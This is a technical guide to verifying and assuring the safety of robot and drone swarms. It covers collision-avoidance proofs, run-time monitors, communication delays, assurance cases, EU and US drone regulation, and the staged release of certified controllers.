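Every route relies on the robots having roughly correct estimates of their positions. If each robot's estimate in the head-on case can be off by 0.3 metres, the true gap may be 0.6 metres smaller than the measured one, so the robots must start braking at a measured distance of 5.6 metres. Errors in speed can matter more, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Robots moving 10 per cent faster than their measured speed need 5.9 metres. Late messages have a similar effect. Of the methods above, only that of Dong and colleagues includes a limit on measurement error in its published proof of collision avoidance.

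The motors also have to perform as modelled. If worn brakes or a slippery floor reduce the braking rate from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, the robots have to start braking when they are 6.5 metres apart. If they start at 5.0 metres, they pass the half-metre limit while each is still moving at 1.5 metres per second. Zhang, So and colleagues tested a hand-written certificate that accounted for motor limits, and a few robots still collided. The team suspects this happened because the simulated robots chose a new action only every 0.03 seconds, while the proof applies to robots that react continuously. At a closing speed of 6 metres per second, two robots come 18 centimetres closer in that time. These are all forms of the reality gap, which a proof does not close.

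A robot in a crowd may have no safe action even when every pair of robots counts as safe. Suppose a robot stands still in a narrow corridor while two others approach from opposite ends at 3 metres per second, each 2 metres away. The head-on formula gives *h* = √(8 × 1.5) − 3 = 0.46 for each pair, so both pairs count as safe. But each result depends on the middle robot accelerating away from the approaching one, and it can't do this in both directions at once. The outer robots are 4 metres apart and must leave a metre between them for the middle robot, so they have 3 metres in which to stop, but they need 4.5.

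A certificate for the whole neighbourhood can avoid this trap by giving such states a negative value long before the robots reach them. The verifier then has to confirm that a safe action exists in every state with a positive value. In training, Zhang, So and colleagues let their program violate the barrier conditions, at a heavy penalty, when no set of actions satisfied them all. This allows training to continue, but on a real swarm a violation would mean that the guarantee no longer held. An assessor should ask what the robots do when the program finds no safe action, and whether a run-time monitor takes over.

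Caution can also bring a swarm to a standstill, as under the nine-metre rule, because a barrier certificate doesn't require stopped robots to move again. As Zhang, So and colleagues put more robots into the same space, fewer reached their goals, probably because of such deadlocks. In the same tests, a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning got nearly all its robots to their goals, but more of them collided. With the hand-written certificate that accounted for motor limits, robots braked as hard as possible whenever no acceptable action was found. This kept almost all of them safe, but many never reached their goals.

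Assessors should ask for the collision rate and the arrival rate from the same trials, at the highest density in the operating envelope. The second certificate of Zhou and colleagues is more thorough, because its proof includes progress towards the goal. Where the robots are likely to block each other completely, a planner or a rule about which robot goes first may be simpler.

### Choosing a route

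Designers can make verification much easier before training starts. Farooq and Iqbal also used trees to copy policies whose drones exchange continuous values instead of messages from a fixed list. These policies did their task about as well as those with fixed messages, but the trees matched them on only 85 or 86 per cent of decisions, and verification took more than three times as long. The arrangement of a network's units also affects verification time. For the cart and pole, Hosseini and colleagues' program needed at most 12 seconds to verify a policy with two layers of 16 units, but it ran out of time on two of four requirements for a policy with one layer of 32.

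A team that hasn't yet trained its policy should therefore choose the verifier first and keep the network within the verifier's limits. If a large network performs much better, the team can still use it, but the safety case must rest on testing or on a separate safeguard that has been proved correct.

| Route | Choose it when | Largest test and computing time | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
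| Barrier certificate written by hand | Robots move simply and meet in pairs | The head-on case takes a few lines of arithmetic | The pair never collides, if sensors and brakes perform as assumed |
| Learned graph certificate | The swarm is large or changes size | 1,024 simulated robots and 8 real drones; 3 hours of training | Good test results, but no guarantee until someone verifies the networks |
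| Retraining on counterexamples | The barrier network is small enough for a verifier | 1,024 simulated drones; no verification time reported | In the work of Zhang, Li and colleagues, only that a copy of *h* has the right sign |
| Reachable sets for pairs | A few robots have fixed goals and know each other's positions | 10 simulated robots; about 5 minutes per pair | No collision at any time, if every pair passes |
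| Bounded model checking | A short manoeuvre is critical or the policy has a memory | 4 simulated robots for 9 steps; time grows almost exponentially | The requirement holds from every starting state for that many steps |
| Decision tree | The policy has few actions and people need to read its rules | 7 simulated drones; 3 hours 46 minutes | An estimated collision rate for the tree, which tests must confirm for the network |

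## Checking and enforcing safety while the swarm runs

A proof made before a mission can't guarantee that its assumptions will still hold an hour into it, when the floor may be wet or the brakes weaker. Robots can measure some of these changes as they happen, for example by comparing the braking they command with how fast they actually slow down. The software in Melbourne estimated the wind from the drones' tilt, but nothing there acted on the estimate.

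Run-time assurance adds a simple, trusted monitor that overrides an untrusted controller when danger is close. Engineers can use a controller that nobody can verify, because they can prove the monitor and its emergency action correct instead.

### Controller, monitor, switch and fallback

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the standard design, called Simplex. An untrusted controller runs the robot in normal operation. A monitor compares the robot's state or predicted path with the safety limits, and a switching rule determines when control passes to a trusted fallback, such as braking to a halt.

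The switch has to happen while the fallback can still work, which in the head-on case means before the robots are less than 5 metres apart. A common rule is to check at every step whether the robot could follow its normal controller for one more step and still stop safely afterwards. If it couldn't, the fallback takes over immediately, since the previous check showed that the robot can still stop safely from its current position. The robot can therefore always stop safely, as long as the predictions are accurate.

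The fallback can be very simple. On the research drones of *SwarmNxt* (2026), a safety program lands a drone if it leaves a set zone or becomes too uncertain of its position. A more capable fallback may be too complicated to prove safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of their case studies, neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands still kept a group of F-16s from colliding.

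### Comparing reachable sets in flight

The most thorough outdoor test of this idea on a swarm is that of Phillips and colleagues. Their eight drones each carried a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and a low-power radio. Every half second, each drone went through these steps:

1. It took its estimated position and velocity, allowed for GPS error, and calculated a box meant to contain everywhere it could be in the next four seconds.
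2. It refined the box. A single four-second step gives a large box quickly, and halving the step gives a tighter one, so the program kept halving until about 5 milliseconds had passed.
3. It broadcast the box with the time at which the prediction would expire.
4. It compared its own box with each unexpired box it received from another drone.
5. If two boxes overlapped, it braked and hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear.

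To test the system, the team flew the drones at the same altitude on a slow tracking mission over 7,800 square metres. The ground station then ordered all of them to the same point, as a faulty swarm controller might. The drones detected every forced collision an average of 3.2 seconds in advance and avoided them all.

The number of forced collisions is unclear. The results section counts 140 deliberate attempts, but the abstract uses the same number for all outdoor flights by individual drones, including six flights by the full swarm. Six flights of eight drones make only 48 drone flights. With 140 attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as 2 per cent, but with only 48 it could be as high as 6 per cent. If each swarm flight counts as one trial, because its drones shared the same weather and radio conditions, the rate could be as high as 39 per cent. The test is good evidence that the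 method works outdoors, but it can't support a claim about rare failures.

The team had to simplify the method to run it on small drones. The first version, written in Python, was too slow, so they rewrote it in C++. They also ruled out checking all the drones on one central computer because the radios were too unreliable. The only avoidance manoeuvre was to stop.

The simplification that most affects the guarantee is the assumption that a drone keeps roughly its current velocity. A drone that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for four seconds ends up 16 metres beyond its predicted position. Recomputing the box every half second corrects most of this error, and the margin for velocity error absorbs some of the rest. But a drone can still leave its box, so the box is not a true reachable set. If two boxes don't overlap, the drones are probably safe for four seconds, but nobody has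 proved this.

### Delay, lost messages and swarm size

One complete check took about 500 to 520 milliseconds. Calculating a box took about 5 milliseconds, comparing two boxes took less than 1 millisecond, and the broadcast typically took 300 to 500 milliseconds.

Two robots closing at 6 metres per second come 3 metres nearer in half a second. In the head-on case, the monitor would therefore have to raise the alarm at 8 metres instead of 5. The team's drones could fly at 10 metres per second, so two of them meeting head-on would come 10 metres nearer in the same half second.

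In the second phase of flights, each drone's slowest broadcast took much longer, between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds. In 2.8 seconds, the same two robots get almost 17 metres closer, and only 1.2 seconds of the four-second prediction remain.

About 40 per cent of messages never arrived. Phillips and colleagues argued that this was tolerable if a drone had time to send five messages before a collision, since the chance of losing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. However, their formula for the longest safe interval between messages adds the broadcast delay to the four-second horizon when it should subtract it, because a delay leaves less time. The corrected interval is (4 − delay) / 4. For a delay of half a second this gives 0.875 seconds, so their half-second interval was short enough. For a delay of 2.8 seconds it gives 0.3 seconds, so half a second is too long. Even the corrected formula allows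 the fifth message to arrive at the moment of impact, with no time to brake. The 1 per cent figure also assumes that the losses are independent.

A drone that receives no message detects no overlap and keeps flying. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) recommends that a swarm monitor report "unknown" in such cases instead of silently giving the all-clear. Stopping at every "unknown" would be impractical, though. If 40 per cent of messages are lost, the last three from a given neighbour are all missing 6.4 per cent of the time. In a swarm of eight, a drone that stopped after three missed messages in a row from any neighbour would have reason to stop 37 per cent of the time. Slowing down as the information gets older is more practical, because a slower drone can tolerate a longer delay.

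The load also grows with the swarm. Eight drones make 56 comparisons in each round, seven per drone, and 100 drones make 9,900. The onboard computers can handle this. Phillips and colleagues calculated a limit of 3,968 drones from their first flights, though the slowest times in the second phase lower that to about 630. The radio channel would fill up much sooner. Eight drones send 16 messages a second and 100 send 200, and in a mesh network they may also have to relay one another's messages. Delays and losses increase as the channel fills, so the monitor becomes less reliable in larger swarms. The team suggests giving each drone its own time slot for sending. Broadcasting only to nearby drones would also help.

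### A monitor on separate hardware

A monitor that shares a computer with the controller can crash along with it. Giacomossi and colleagues therefore designed theirs to run on separate hardware, with its own data link to the flight computer so that a flood of messages on the main network can't block an emergency command. Nobody has built or flown this monitor, and the evidence for it is a design, a reliability calculation and a worked scenario.

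The monitor enforces three contracts, one for each of the systems it watches:

| System | What triggers the monitor | Health state | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | A motor's speed doesn't match its command, or the battery voltage is too low | Degraded | Limit the drone's speed |
| Navigation | Satellite positioning is too inaccurate | Failed | Land |
| Communication | The swarm's regular signal has stopped, or the radio signal is too weak | Failed | Return to base |

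A healthy system has the state "nominal". The drone broadcasts its three states to the swarm, which uses them to reassign work. A drone with degraded propulsion can't do tasks that need agile flying, but it can still hover as a radio relay. In the worked scenario, a motor loses 40 per cent of its thrust. The monitor is meant to limit the drone's speed within 100 milliseconds, and neighbouring drones are meant to take over its search area within half a second.

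The reliability calculation uses a Markov model, which lists the conditions a drone can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. Here the conditions are normal flight, a fault that the monitor has contained, and an uncontrolled crash. If the flight computer fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the monitor catches a share *C* of those failures, and the monitor's own hardware causes a crash at a rate of 10⁻⁸, then

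crash rate ≈ 10⁻⁴ × (1 − *C*) + 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The hazard table limits such crashes to 10⁻⁷ per hour. That leaves 9 × 10⁻⁸ for missed faults, so 1 − *C* must be below 0.0009, which means the monitor must catch more than 99.91 per cent of critical faults. This requirement would rise to 99.991 per cent if the flight computer failed ten times as often, and fall to 91 per cent if it failed one-hundredth as often.

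Giacomossi and colleagues think that established aviation hardware can reach 99.91 per cent, but they haven't measured it. Testers could check the figure by deliberately introducing faults and counting the misses. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,300 faults in a row without a miss, and those faults would have to resemble the ones that occur in service.

The calculation leaves out the chance of a second failure while a damaged drone is flying home. The team puts this chance at no more than 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and describes it as below the limit of 10⁻⁷, although it is 170 times larger. The two numbers aren't comparable, because the 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ chance applies only after a first failure. Multiplying it by the first failure's rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour gives at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is well below the limit. The omission is therefore harmless if the failures are independent, but the published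 reason for it is wrong.

Collisions between drones are a bigger problem. Giacomossi and colleagues rely on the monitor to stop corrupted flight paths from the swarm software, but none of the three contracts covers the distance to another drone. A drone with healthy motors, good positioning and a strong radio signal could fly into its neighbour without breaking any of them. Even if the monitor caught 99.91 per cent of corrupted paths, the software could produce no more than about one every 900,000 hours without the collision rate exceeding its limit of 10⁻⁹. The design needs a fourth contract, on separation, which could use something like the reachable-set comparison.

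The monitor also needs to be placed where it can block commands. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a coast, each with its own safety monitor. They replaced one drone's control program with a hostile version that flew the drone at a building. When the monitor sent its veto to the hostile program, the program ignored it and the drone hit the building in all ten runs. When a separate program between the controller and the autopilot enforced the veto, the drone stopped about 6 metres short of the building in all ten runs.

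The same team found that a faulty clock could make the monitor fail in two ways. When the clock was stuck at zero, all the sensor data seemed out of date, and the monitor grounded a healthy vehicle. When it was stuck at a plausible time, readings never seemed to age, so the monitor kept accepting data from sensors that had stopped working. Giving the monitor its own timer would prevent both failures. This is particularly important in a swarm, because drones often set their clocks by GPS and one disturbance could affect them all.

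### False alarms

Every unnecessary override wastes time, and a robot that stops suddenly is an obstacle to those behind it. If each drone makes one false stop in ten hours, a swarm of 100 makes ten every hour. The outdoor trials by Phillips and colleagues provide little evidence about false stops, because the planned mission contained no manoeuvre that should have set off the alarm. But large boxes cause false alarms. In one of the team's examples, the boxes calculated for two drones in 1 millisecond overlapped, but more precise boxes calculated in 50 milliseconds did not.

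The switching rule also makes a large difference. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three rules in a simulated hallway. A robot had to reach a goal while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback was to retreat into a pocket in the wall.

| Rule | Time under the normal controller | Reached the goal |
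|---|---|---|
| Adjust the command so that an immediate retreat always remains possible | 28.8% | No |
| Allow one more step if the robot can then retreat safely | 55.3% | No |
| Allow the controller to continue if a safe retreat exists at any time in the next 10 seconds | 87.5% | Yes |

With the first two rules, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never completed its task. The third rule, gatekeeper, let it wait for the obstacle to pass and then go to the goal, because the goal was also a safe place to end up.

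A swarm may gain less from such a rule. The rule depends on predicting an obstacle's motion for many seconds, and a longer prediction reduces false alarms only as long as it is accurate. Accurate prediction is easy when the obstacle moves at constant speed, but robots in a swarm change course in response to each other, and each may have a monitor that can override it at any moment.

### Overrides that create new conflicts

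Two robots can each make a correction that looks safe and still be unsafe together. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simulations of up to 30 robots with different braking and turning abilities. Its filter can apply the controller's chosen action, the start of an emergency stop, or a blend of the two. Before each step, the filter checks that every pair of nearby robots could still stop without coming too close to each other.

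In one version, each robot chose its own blend and assumed that its neighbour would choose the same. Two choices that had passed the check separately failed it together in 13 of 50 trials with 20 robots and in 26 of 50 with 30 robots. Such a failure leaves the pair without a stop that the filter has checked, although it isn't yet a collision.

The team's remedy is to make robots use the same blend when they are close together, either directly or through a chain of neighbours. With this change, none of these failures occurred, and no pair broke the separation limit in 150 trials with 10 to 30 robots. However, the robots braked more. With 30 robots, those near others made a full emergency stop on 8.6 per cent of steps, compared with 0.7 per cent when each chose its own blend. About 86 per cent of robots reached their goals. Without the filter, 90 per cent did, but robots came too close in 43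 of the 50 trials.

Robots need fast communication to share a decision. The simulated robots agreed on a blend every 0.05 seconds, whereas the outdoor drones typically took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to deliver one message. A swarm with radios that slow would have to fly slower or further apart to use the method. One pair of robots in a difficult position can also make a whole chain of robots brake. The safety proof assumes that two robots can still stop safely when they first come within range of each other, so it doesn't hold if one of them approaches undetected.

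Robots can avoid some of this communication by agreeing on rules in advance. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) gave each robot its own monitor and fallback controller. They proved that the group is safe if every robot's monitor keeps to its local conditions. Engineers still have to choose local conditions that are compatible when several robots switch controllers at the same time.

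A monitor can also miss a conflict because of where its sensors point. In one simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, the mission software kept reissuing the same order, and both drones chased the same target. Their monitors were running but didn't prevent a collision, because each drone's distance sensor was a single forward-pointing beam and the drones approached each other from above and below. After the impact, the monitors detected that the drones had tipped over, but an order to hold position couldn't right them.

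### Fallbacks for a whole swarm

Stopping is the simplest fallback for a group of robots, but it works only if they can all stop. If one robot brakes in front of another that can't brake in time, they will still collide. *GAMBIT* (2026), which plans paths for groups of robots, relies on the fact that compatible actions always exist if every interacting robot can fall back on a stopping path.

For drones, stopping is also temporary, because hovering drains their batteries. In the trials by Phillips and colleagues, the drones hovered until someone on the ground sent the all-clear. That message may never arrive, so the swarm needs a deadline after which it stops hovering and takes another action.

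Giacomossi and colleagues propose that drones returning to base fly at different altitudes, assigned in advance by their identification numbers. This requires no messages during the emergency, which helps when the radio has failed. But a drone has to climb or descend through other drones' altitudes to reach its own, and again to land. With 3 metres between levels, 50 drones would also need a stack 147 metres tall, which is above the 120 metres that many countries allow for ordinary drone flights. Larger swarms would have to reuse altitudes in different areas or return in groups.

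Their navigation contract has no such arrangement. It requires a drone to land when its positioning becomes unreliable, so a radio disturbance could make dozens land at once, as in Sydney. The drones then need a way to stay apart that works without accurate positions. One option is to stagger the landings by identification number, starting with the lowest layer, if the drones can hold their height and limit drift while they wait.

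### Limiting the density of a swarm

Some requirements concern an area rather than a pair of robots, such as the limit on robots near the cloakroom's fire exit. Niu and Notomista (2026), in *It Is Much Safer to Be Sparse than Connected*, enforce a limit of this kind by controlling the swarm's density. They represent each robot as a cloud of probability around its measured position, because neither its location nor its movement is exact. Adding the clouds gives the density *ρ* at every point on the map. The safety condition for a danger zone *A* is

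*h* = *ε* − ∫<sub>*A*</sub> *ρ*² ≥ 0,

where *ε* is a small allowance. The program squares the density at every point in the zone, adds up the results and keeps the total below *ε*. As with other barrier certificates, it limits how fast *h* may fall as it approaches zero. Subject to that limit, it steers the swarm towards a desired distribution.

Squaring the density penalises crowding. Two separate clouds of equal size count as 1 + 1 = 2, but if they coincide, the density doubles and they count as 2² = 4. A spread-out swarm therefore meets the condition more easily, which explains the paper's title.

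A safe density doesn't always mean that each robot is safe. In the team's first method, the program calculated a velocity for every point on the map. A robot with an uncertain position is represented by a cloud that covers many points. Those points may have conflicting velocities, but the robot can follow only the velocity at the cloud's centre. The calculated density then stays within the limit even as the robot drives towards the danger zone. Niu and Notomista solved this by calculating one velocity for each robot.

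That takes longer as the swarm grows, so they also developed a faster version. It divides the map into cells, one around each robot, and counts only that robot's cloud in its cell. The running time stayed nearly constant for up to 20 robots. But it ignores the parts of clouds that spill into neighbouring cells, so this version overestimates safety when robots are close together.

In 100 simulated runs with six robots, neither version broke the limit. An older method, which plans the whole route in advance, broke it in 19 of 100 runs with a single robot because it couldn't adjust to new position measurements. In a physical test, six wheeled robots tracked by an indoor system drove around a danger zone in a 4-metre square and stayed within the limit, but this was one run of less than half a minute.

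The condition doesn't prevent robots from colliding with each other, inside or outside the zone. The allowance *ε* also permits a small density in the zone, so the method is better suited to keeping a swarm away from smoke or rough ground than to keeping robots off a person. Engineers would have to combine it with a separate monitor for pairs of robots and for people.

### Forecasting the mission for an operator

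Monitors of this kind cover the next few seconds. An operator also needs to know whether the mission is likely to succeed, which they can't tell by watching dozens of individual drones. In *Successful Swarms*, Gu, Hunt and colleagues built a program that calculates the probability that a simulated delivery swarm will finish all its deliveries, given its current state. The model includes each drone's distance from base and battery level, the remaining deliveries, and a failure rate for each area.

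Exact model checking was far too slow for this purpose. With four drones and five deliveries it took almost three days, and with five drones the computer ran out of memory. Statistical model checking took at most a second for four drones. In 100 repetitions for each swarm size, its answers were always within 2 per cent of the exact ones.

The operator can also test a decision before making it, for example by asking how the probability of finishing the job would change with one more drone or without recharging. Faster drones can improve that probability but use more battery power, and the program estimates both effects. The forecast can reveal a liveness problem early, such as when a swarm is flying safely with no alarms but has too little battery power left to finish.

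The forecast is less useful as a safety warning. Its model treats the drones as independent, so in the model adding a drone never increases the chance of a collision, and no gust can bring down the whole swarm. An operator who relied on the forecast alone would tend to send more drones into an already crowded space. The forecast also needs up-to-date information from every drone, which a swarm losing 40 per cent of its messages may be unable to provide.

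Gu and colleagues haven't tested how operators respond to the forecast. Their interface shows the probability as a percentage, on a scale from red to green. An operator might react too late to a slow decline, or trust a green figure based on old data. Showing the age of the data next to the percentage would help with the second problem.

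## Approving, releasing and changing a certified controller

Before a swarm runs near people, someone has to assemble the proofs, test results and monitors, decide whether they are enough and take responsibility for that decision. Every robot then has to receive the exact controller that was approved, and the evidence has to be updated to cover later changes.

AERoS, a process for assuring emergent behaviour, divides this work into six stages. Abeywickrama and colleagues proposed it in 2023, adapting it from AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine-learning components. Safety work runs alongside development, and a team that finds a problem at any stage can return to an earlier one. AERoS has no rules about who signs off each stage, so the last column below is a suggestion.

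| Stage | Evidence needed to pass | Who could sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Hazards, descriptions of the robots and their surroundings, and safety requirements for the whole swarm | Safety engineer and operator |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable limits for normal running, partial failure and the worst case, with an expert's review | Independent safety engineer |
| 3. Data | Test environments, measures of success and a log of assumptions about sensing | Head of testing |
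| 4. Behaviour design | A candidate controller, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Lead developer |
| 5. Verification | Results of proofs, simulations and physical tests for each requirement | An engineer who didn't write the controller |
| 6. Deployment | A log of expected differences between tests and reality, and trials of the complete system | The operator's accountable manager, then the regulator where the law requires it |

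Stage 3 requires engineers to repeat simulations the same number of times in each test environment and to cover every type of failure. This prevents a team from testing mostly easy missions. To estimate the failure rate in service, they then have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs, as they do after a deliberate search for failures.

The log in stage 6 is easy to neglect. *A Multi-Level Corroborative Approach for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes two simplifications in a cloakroom simulator that belong in such a log. The simpler of the paper's simulators modelled the carriers as discs 25 centimetres across, although the real ones measured 33, and it removed each carrier after delivery. Both simplifications give the robots more room than they really have. An assessor should expect a log entry for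 each, along with a physical test of its effect.

AERoS also requires the team to be able to shut down the whole swarm during these trials. The 2023 paper has no worked example of the complete process, so it provides little evidence about how long the six stages take.

### Turning the evidence into an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each AERoS stage produces part of the argument. Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* explains. A diagram starts with a goal, which is a claim about the system. Strategies divide the goal into smaller goals until evidence can directly support each one. The diagram also records the context, the assumptions and the justification for each step.

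Suppose six drones photograph steel storage tanks at a chemical plant. They follow the nine-metre braking rule, fly no faster than 5 metres per second and have a separate safety monitor. The top claim, supported by four smaller ones, is that the swarm is acceptably safe for inspecting these tanks with up to six drones when the wind is below 8 metres per second and nobody is in the cleared area underneath.

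| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No two drones come within 2 metres of each other | The braking proof for all 15 pairs, with measured delays and braking rates | Positions are accurate |
| A falling drone lands inside the cleared area | Geofence tests and a calculation of how far a drone drifts as it falls | Positions are accurate and the wind is within its limit |
| Every drone lands within 20 minutes | Model checking of the task rules and battery measurements | Landing spots stay free |
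| A faulty drone lands without hitting another | Trials with deliberately introduced faults | Positions are accurate and only one drone fails at a time |

The weakest assumption is that the drones' positions are accurate. Steel tanks block and reflect satellite signals, so a drone beside one may misjudge its position by a metre or more. If two approaching drones are each wrong by one metre, a measured gap of nine metres may really be seven, which is exactly the distance they need to stop, so they could touch. The geofence would also be off by a metre, and a monitor that used the same positions would detect no problem. Three of the four claims therefore depend on accurate positions, as several safeguards in Melbourne depended on one wind limit.

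The team could fly one drone past every tank while an instrument on the ground measures its true position. Readings taken seconds apart at the same tank share the same reflections, so a thousand of them may provide little more information than one. The flights need to cover different times of day, because the reflections change as the satellites move. If the position errors never exceed half a metre, the drones can start braking at ten metres instead of nine. A sensor that measures the distance between drones directly would be better still, since reflections from the tanks would not affect it in the same way.

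### European drone rules

In the EU, operators in the medium-risk "specific" category can use the SORA risk-assessment method to apply for authorisation. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) introduced the current version, SORA 2.5. The operator describes the flight, rates the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and reduces those risks where possible. The result is a level from I to VI, which determines how strong the evidence must be for 17 safety objectives in areas such as design, maintenance, training and human error.

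EASA sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The last of SORA's ten steps is to compile a "comprehensive safety portfolio", which serves much the same purpose as an assurance case. The national authority then decides whether to authorise the operation. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) makes such permits valid for two years and sets 31 March 2026 as the last date for new applications under the previous version of SORA.

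SORA leaves gaps that matter for swarms. It does not yet cover collisions between drones, so EASA expects operators to have their own way of keeping their aircraft apart. It also excludes security, so the operator needs to assess separately the risk of an intruder taking control. Its target for deaths applies only to people who are not involved in the operation, so a worker at the chemical plant who knowingly agreed to take part would not count towards it.

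JARUS, the international group behind SORA, has started to fill some of the gaps with an annex that covers drones flying relative to each other, described in Unmanned Airspace's *New JARUS document CS-UAS Annex B supports multiple simultaneous unmanned operations*. Authorities that audit swarm operations concentrate on SORA compliance, remote identification, geofences and reliable communications, according to Drones' *Regulatory-Compliant Integration of Drone Swarms*. An applicant with a proof about the controller should explain which of these requirements the proof supports.

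The UK CAA has guidance for operators who want to fly a swarm within the pilot's sight. It defines swarming as controlling more than one aircraft collectively rather than individually, which is broad enough to include light shows.

### American waivers and the proposed rule

US federal regulations allow a pilot to fly only one small drone at a time, but the FAA may waive this rule. The FAA's waiver instructions mention light shows, farm surveys and large-scale mapping as possible uses, provided that automation and monitoring reduce the risk.

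The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Sky Elements, the operator in Orlando, shows the conditions attached to such permission. The FAA gave a smaller company, Silver Sky Shows, a *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) with mostly the same conditions.

| Condition | Sky Elements | Silver Sky Shows |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of drones | 18,825 | 300 |
| Period | 26 September to 31 October 2026 | 13 July 2026 to 31 July 2030 |
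| Place | Within half a nautical mile of a point near Blue Ridge, Texas | Any site that passes the selection procedure in the application |
| People watching the drones | One per 500 drones | One per 100 drones |

Both companies must run simulations before they fly. The pilot and a second certified pilot must sign the pre-flight checklist, although Sky Elements may use a "virtual co-pilot" process for some drones. The crew must also check the wind within ten minutes of launch, but the waivers don't require a measurement at show height. A ground reading like the one in Melbourne could therefore meet this requirement.

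Under another condition, the pilot must ensure that the failure of one drone doesn't interfere with any other. No pilot can test every such failure before a show. A proof that drones can't collide during emergency landings would be suitable evidence, but neither waiver requires one. The Orlando show also had a waiver, as the NTSB noted, so a waiver is no evidence that the crew has loaded the right settings.

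A proposed FAA rule, Part 108, would replace many individual waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), it would cover uses including delivery, farming and inspection. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet industry standards and would not need the type certificate used for conventional aircraft. According to an FAA fact sheet, the agency could issue permits promptly, while certificates would be for operations with higher risks, including those due to fleet size. Certificate holders would need a training programme and a safety management system.

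The FAA published the proposal in August 2025. In January 2026 it asked for more comments in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, on issues including how aircraft make their positions known electronically. The final rule, legally due by 7 December, was still under review early that month, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

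### Ground robots and the place of formal proof

Ground robots come under different laws. In the EU, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have "self-evolving behaviour". A frozen policy doesn't change during use, so manufacturers should ask early whether that phrase covers theirs. Anyone who later modifies a machine in a way its manufacturer did not plan for can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard that needs further protection. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for high-risk AI systems, but these did not yet apply in December 2026.

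None of these drone or machinery rules generally requires a formal proof of a swarm controller for approval. A proof can still support an application, and the CAA recommends model checking or other analysis for some software. In practice, regulators ask applicants to justify the level of safety and let them choose much of the evidence.

### Freezing the controller and checking every copy

Once the evidence is complete, the team should freeze the policy, so that training stops and nobody edits the network. The release record should list everything the proof depends on: the network, the surrounding code, the compiler, the drone's firmware, the map and the settings.

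Settings need as much protection as code. In the AERoS cloakroom, users can choose the number of robots and their maximum speed. If the drones' speed limit is raised from 5 to 6 metres per second, each drone can travel 1.2 metres before braking and 3.6 while braking. Two drones heading towards each other then need 9.6 metres to stop, so they can collide under the nine-metre rule even though the code hasn't changed.

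The team should also verify the network in the form the robots will run. Engineers often round a network's numbers to fit it on a small computer, and rounding can change its decisions. If a proof leaves a margin of 0.01 and rounding can shift the result by 0.05, the proof doesn't cover the installed network.

Each copy can be checked with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Before the motors start, every robot calculates the hashes of its software and settings, and a launch program compares them with the release record, counting a missing answer as a failure. According to the NTSB, the Orlando crew never sent the file containing the final flight paths, which this check could have revealed. It would not have revealed a wrong show centre in the approved file, because a matching hash shows only that the robot has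 that file.

Partial updates are another danger. If three robots in a swarm of ten have a new policy and seven have the old one, 21 of the 45 possible pairs have one robot on each policy. Separate proofs for the old and new policies don't cover these mixed pairs, so the team must either update the whole swarm before it runs again or verify the two versions together.

### Expanding in steps

The first trials should use few robots and keep everyone else away. For a swarm of 50, the steps might look like this:

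| Robots | Pairs | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Faults in sensing, braking and emergency stops |
| 2 | 1 | Unsafe meetings, especially with late or missing messages |
| 6 | 15 | Blocked paths and robots caught between others |
| 20 | 190 | Radio congestion and jams |
| 50 | 1,225 | Any problem at the full planned density |

If a swarm flies 300 missions without a failure, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one mission in 100 fails. At ten missions a day, that takes 30 days. Repeating it for each of the four steps that use more than one robot would take 120 days. Small trials are good for finding faults cheaply, but they can't establish the failure rate of a crowded swarm, so a team with limited time should keep them short and fly most of its missions at full size.

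The team should write down its stopping conditions before the first trial, when nobody is under pressure to continue. Under the two FAA waivers, for example, the pilot must hold the show and land the drones if five or more behave abnormally. The drones must land immediately if three hit the outer geofence, one catches fire, or two collide without a normal failsafe response.

The limit of five is much stricter for a large fleet. If failures are independent, a show with 300 drones has less than a 5 per cent chance of reaching the limit when each drone's chance of behaving abnormally is below about one in 150. With 18,825 drones, each drone's chance must be below about one in 9,600 for the same result.

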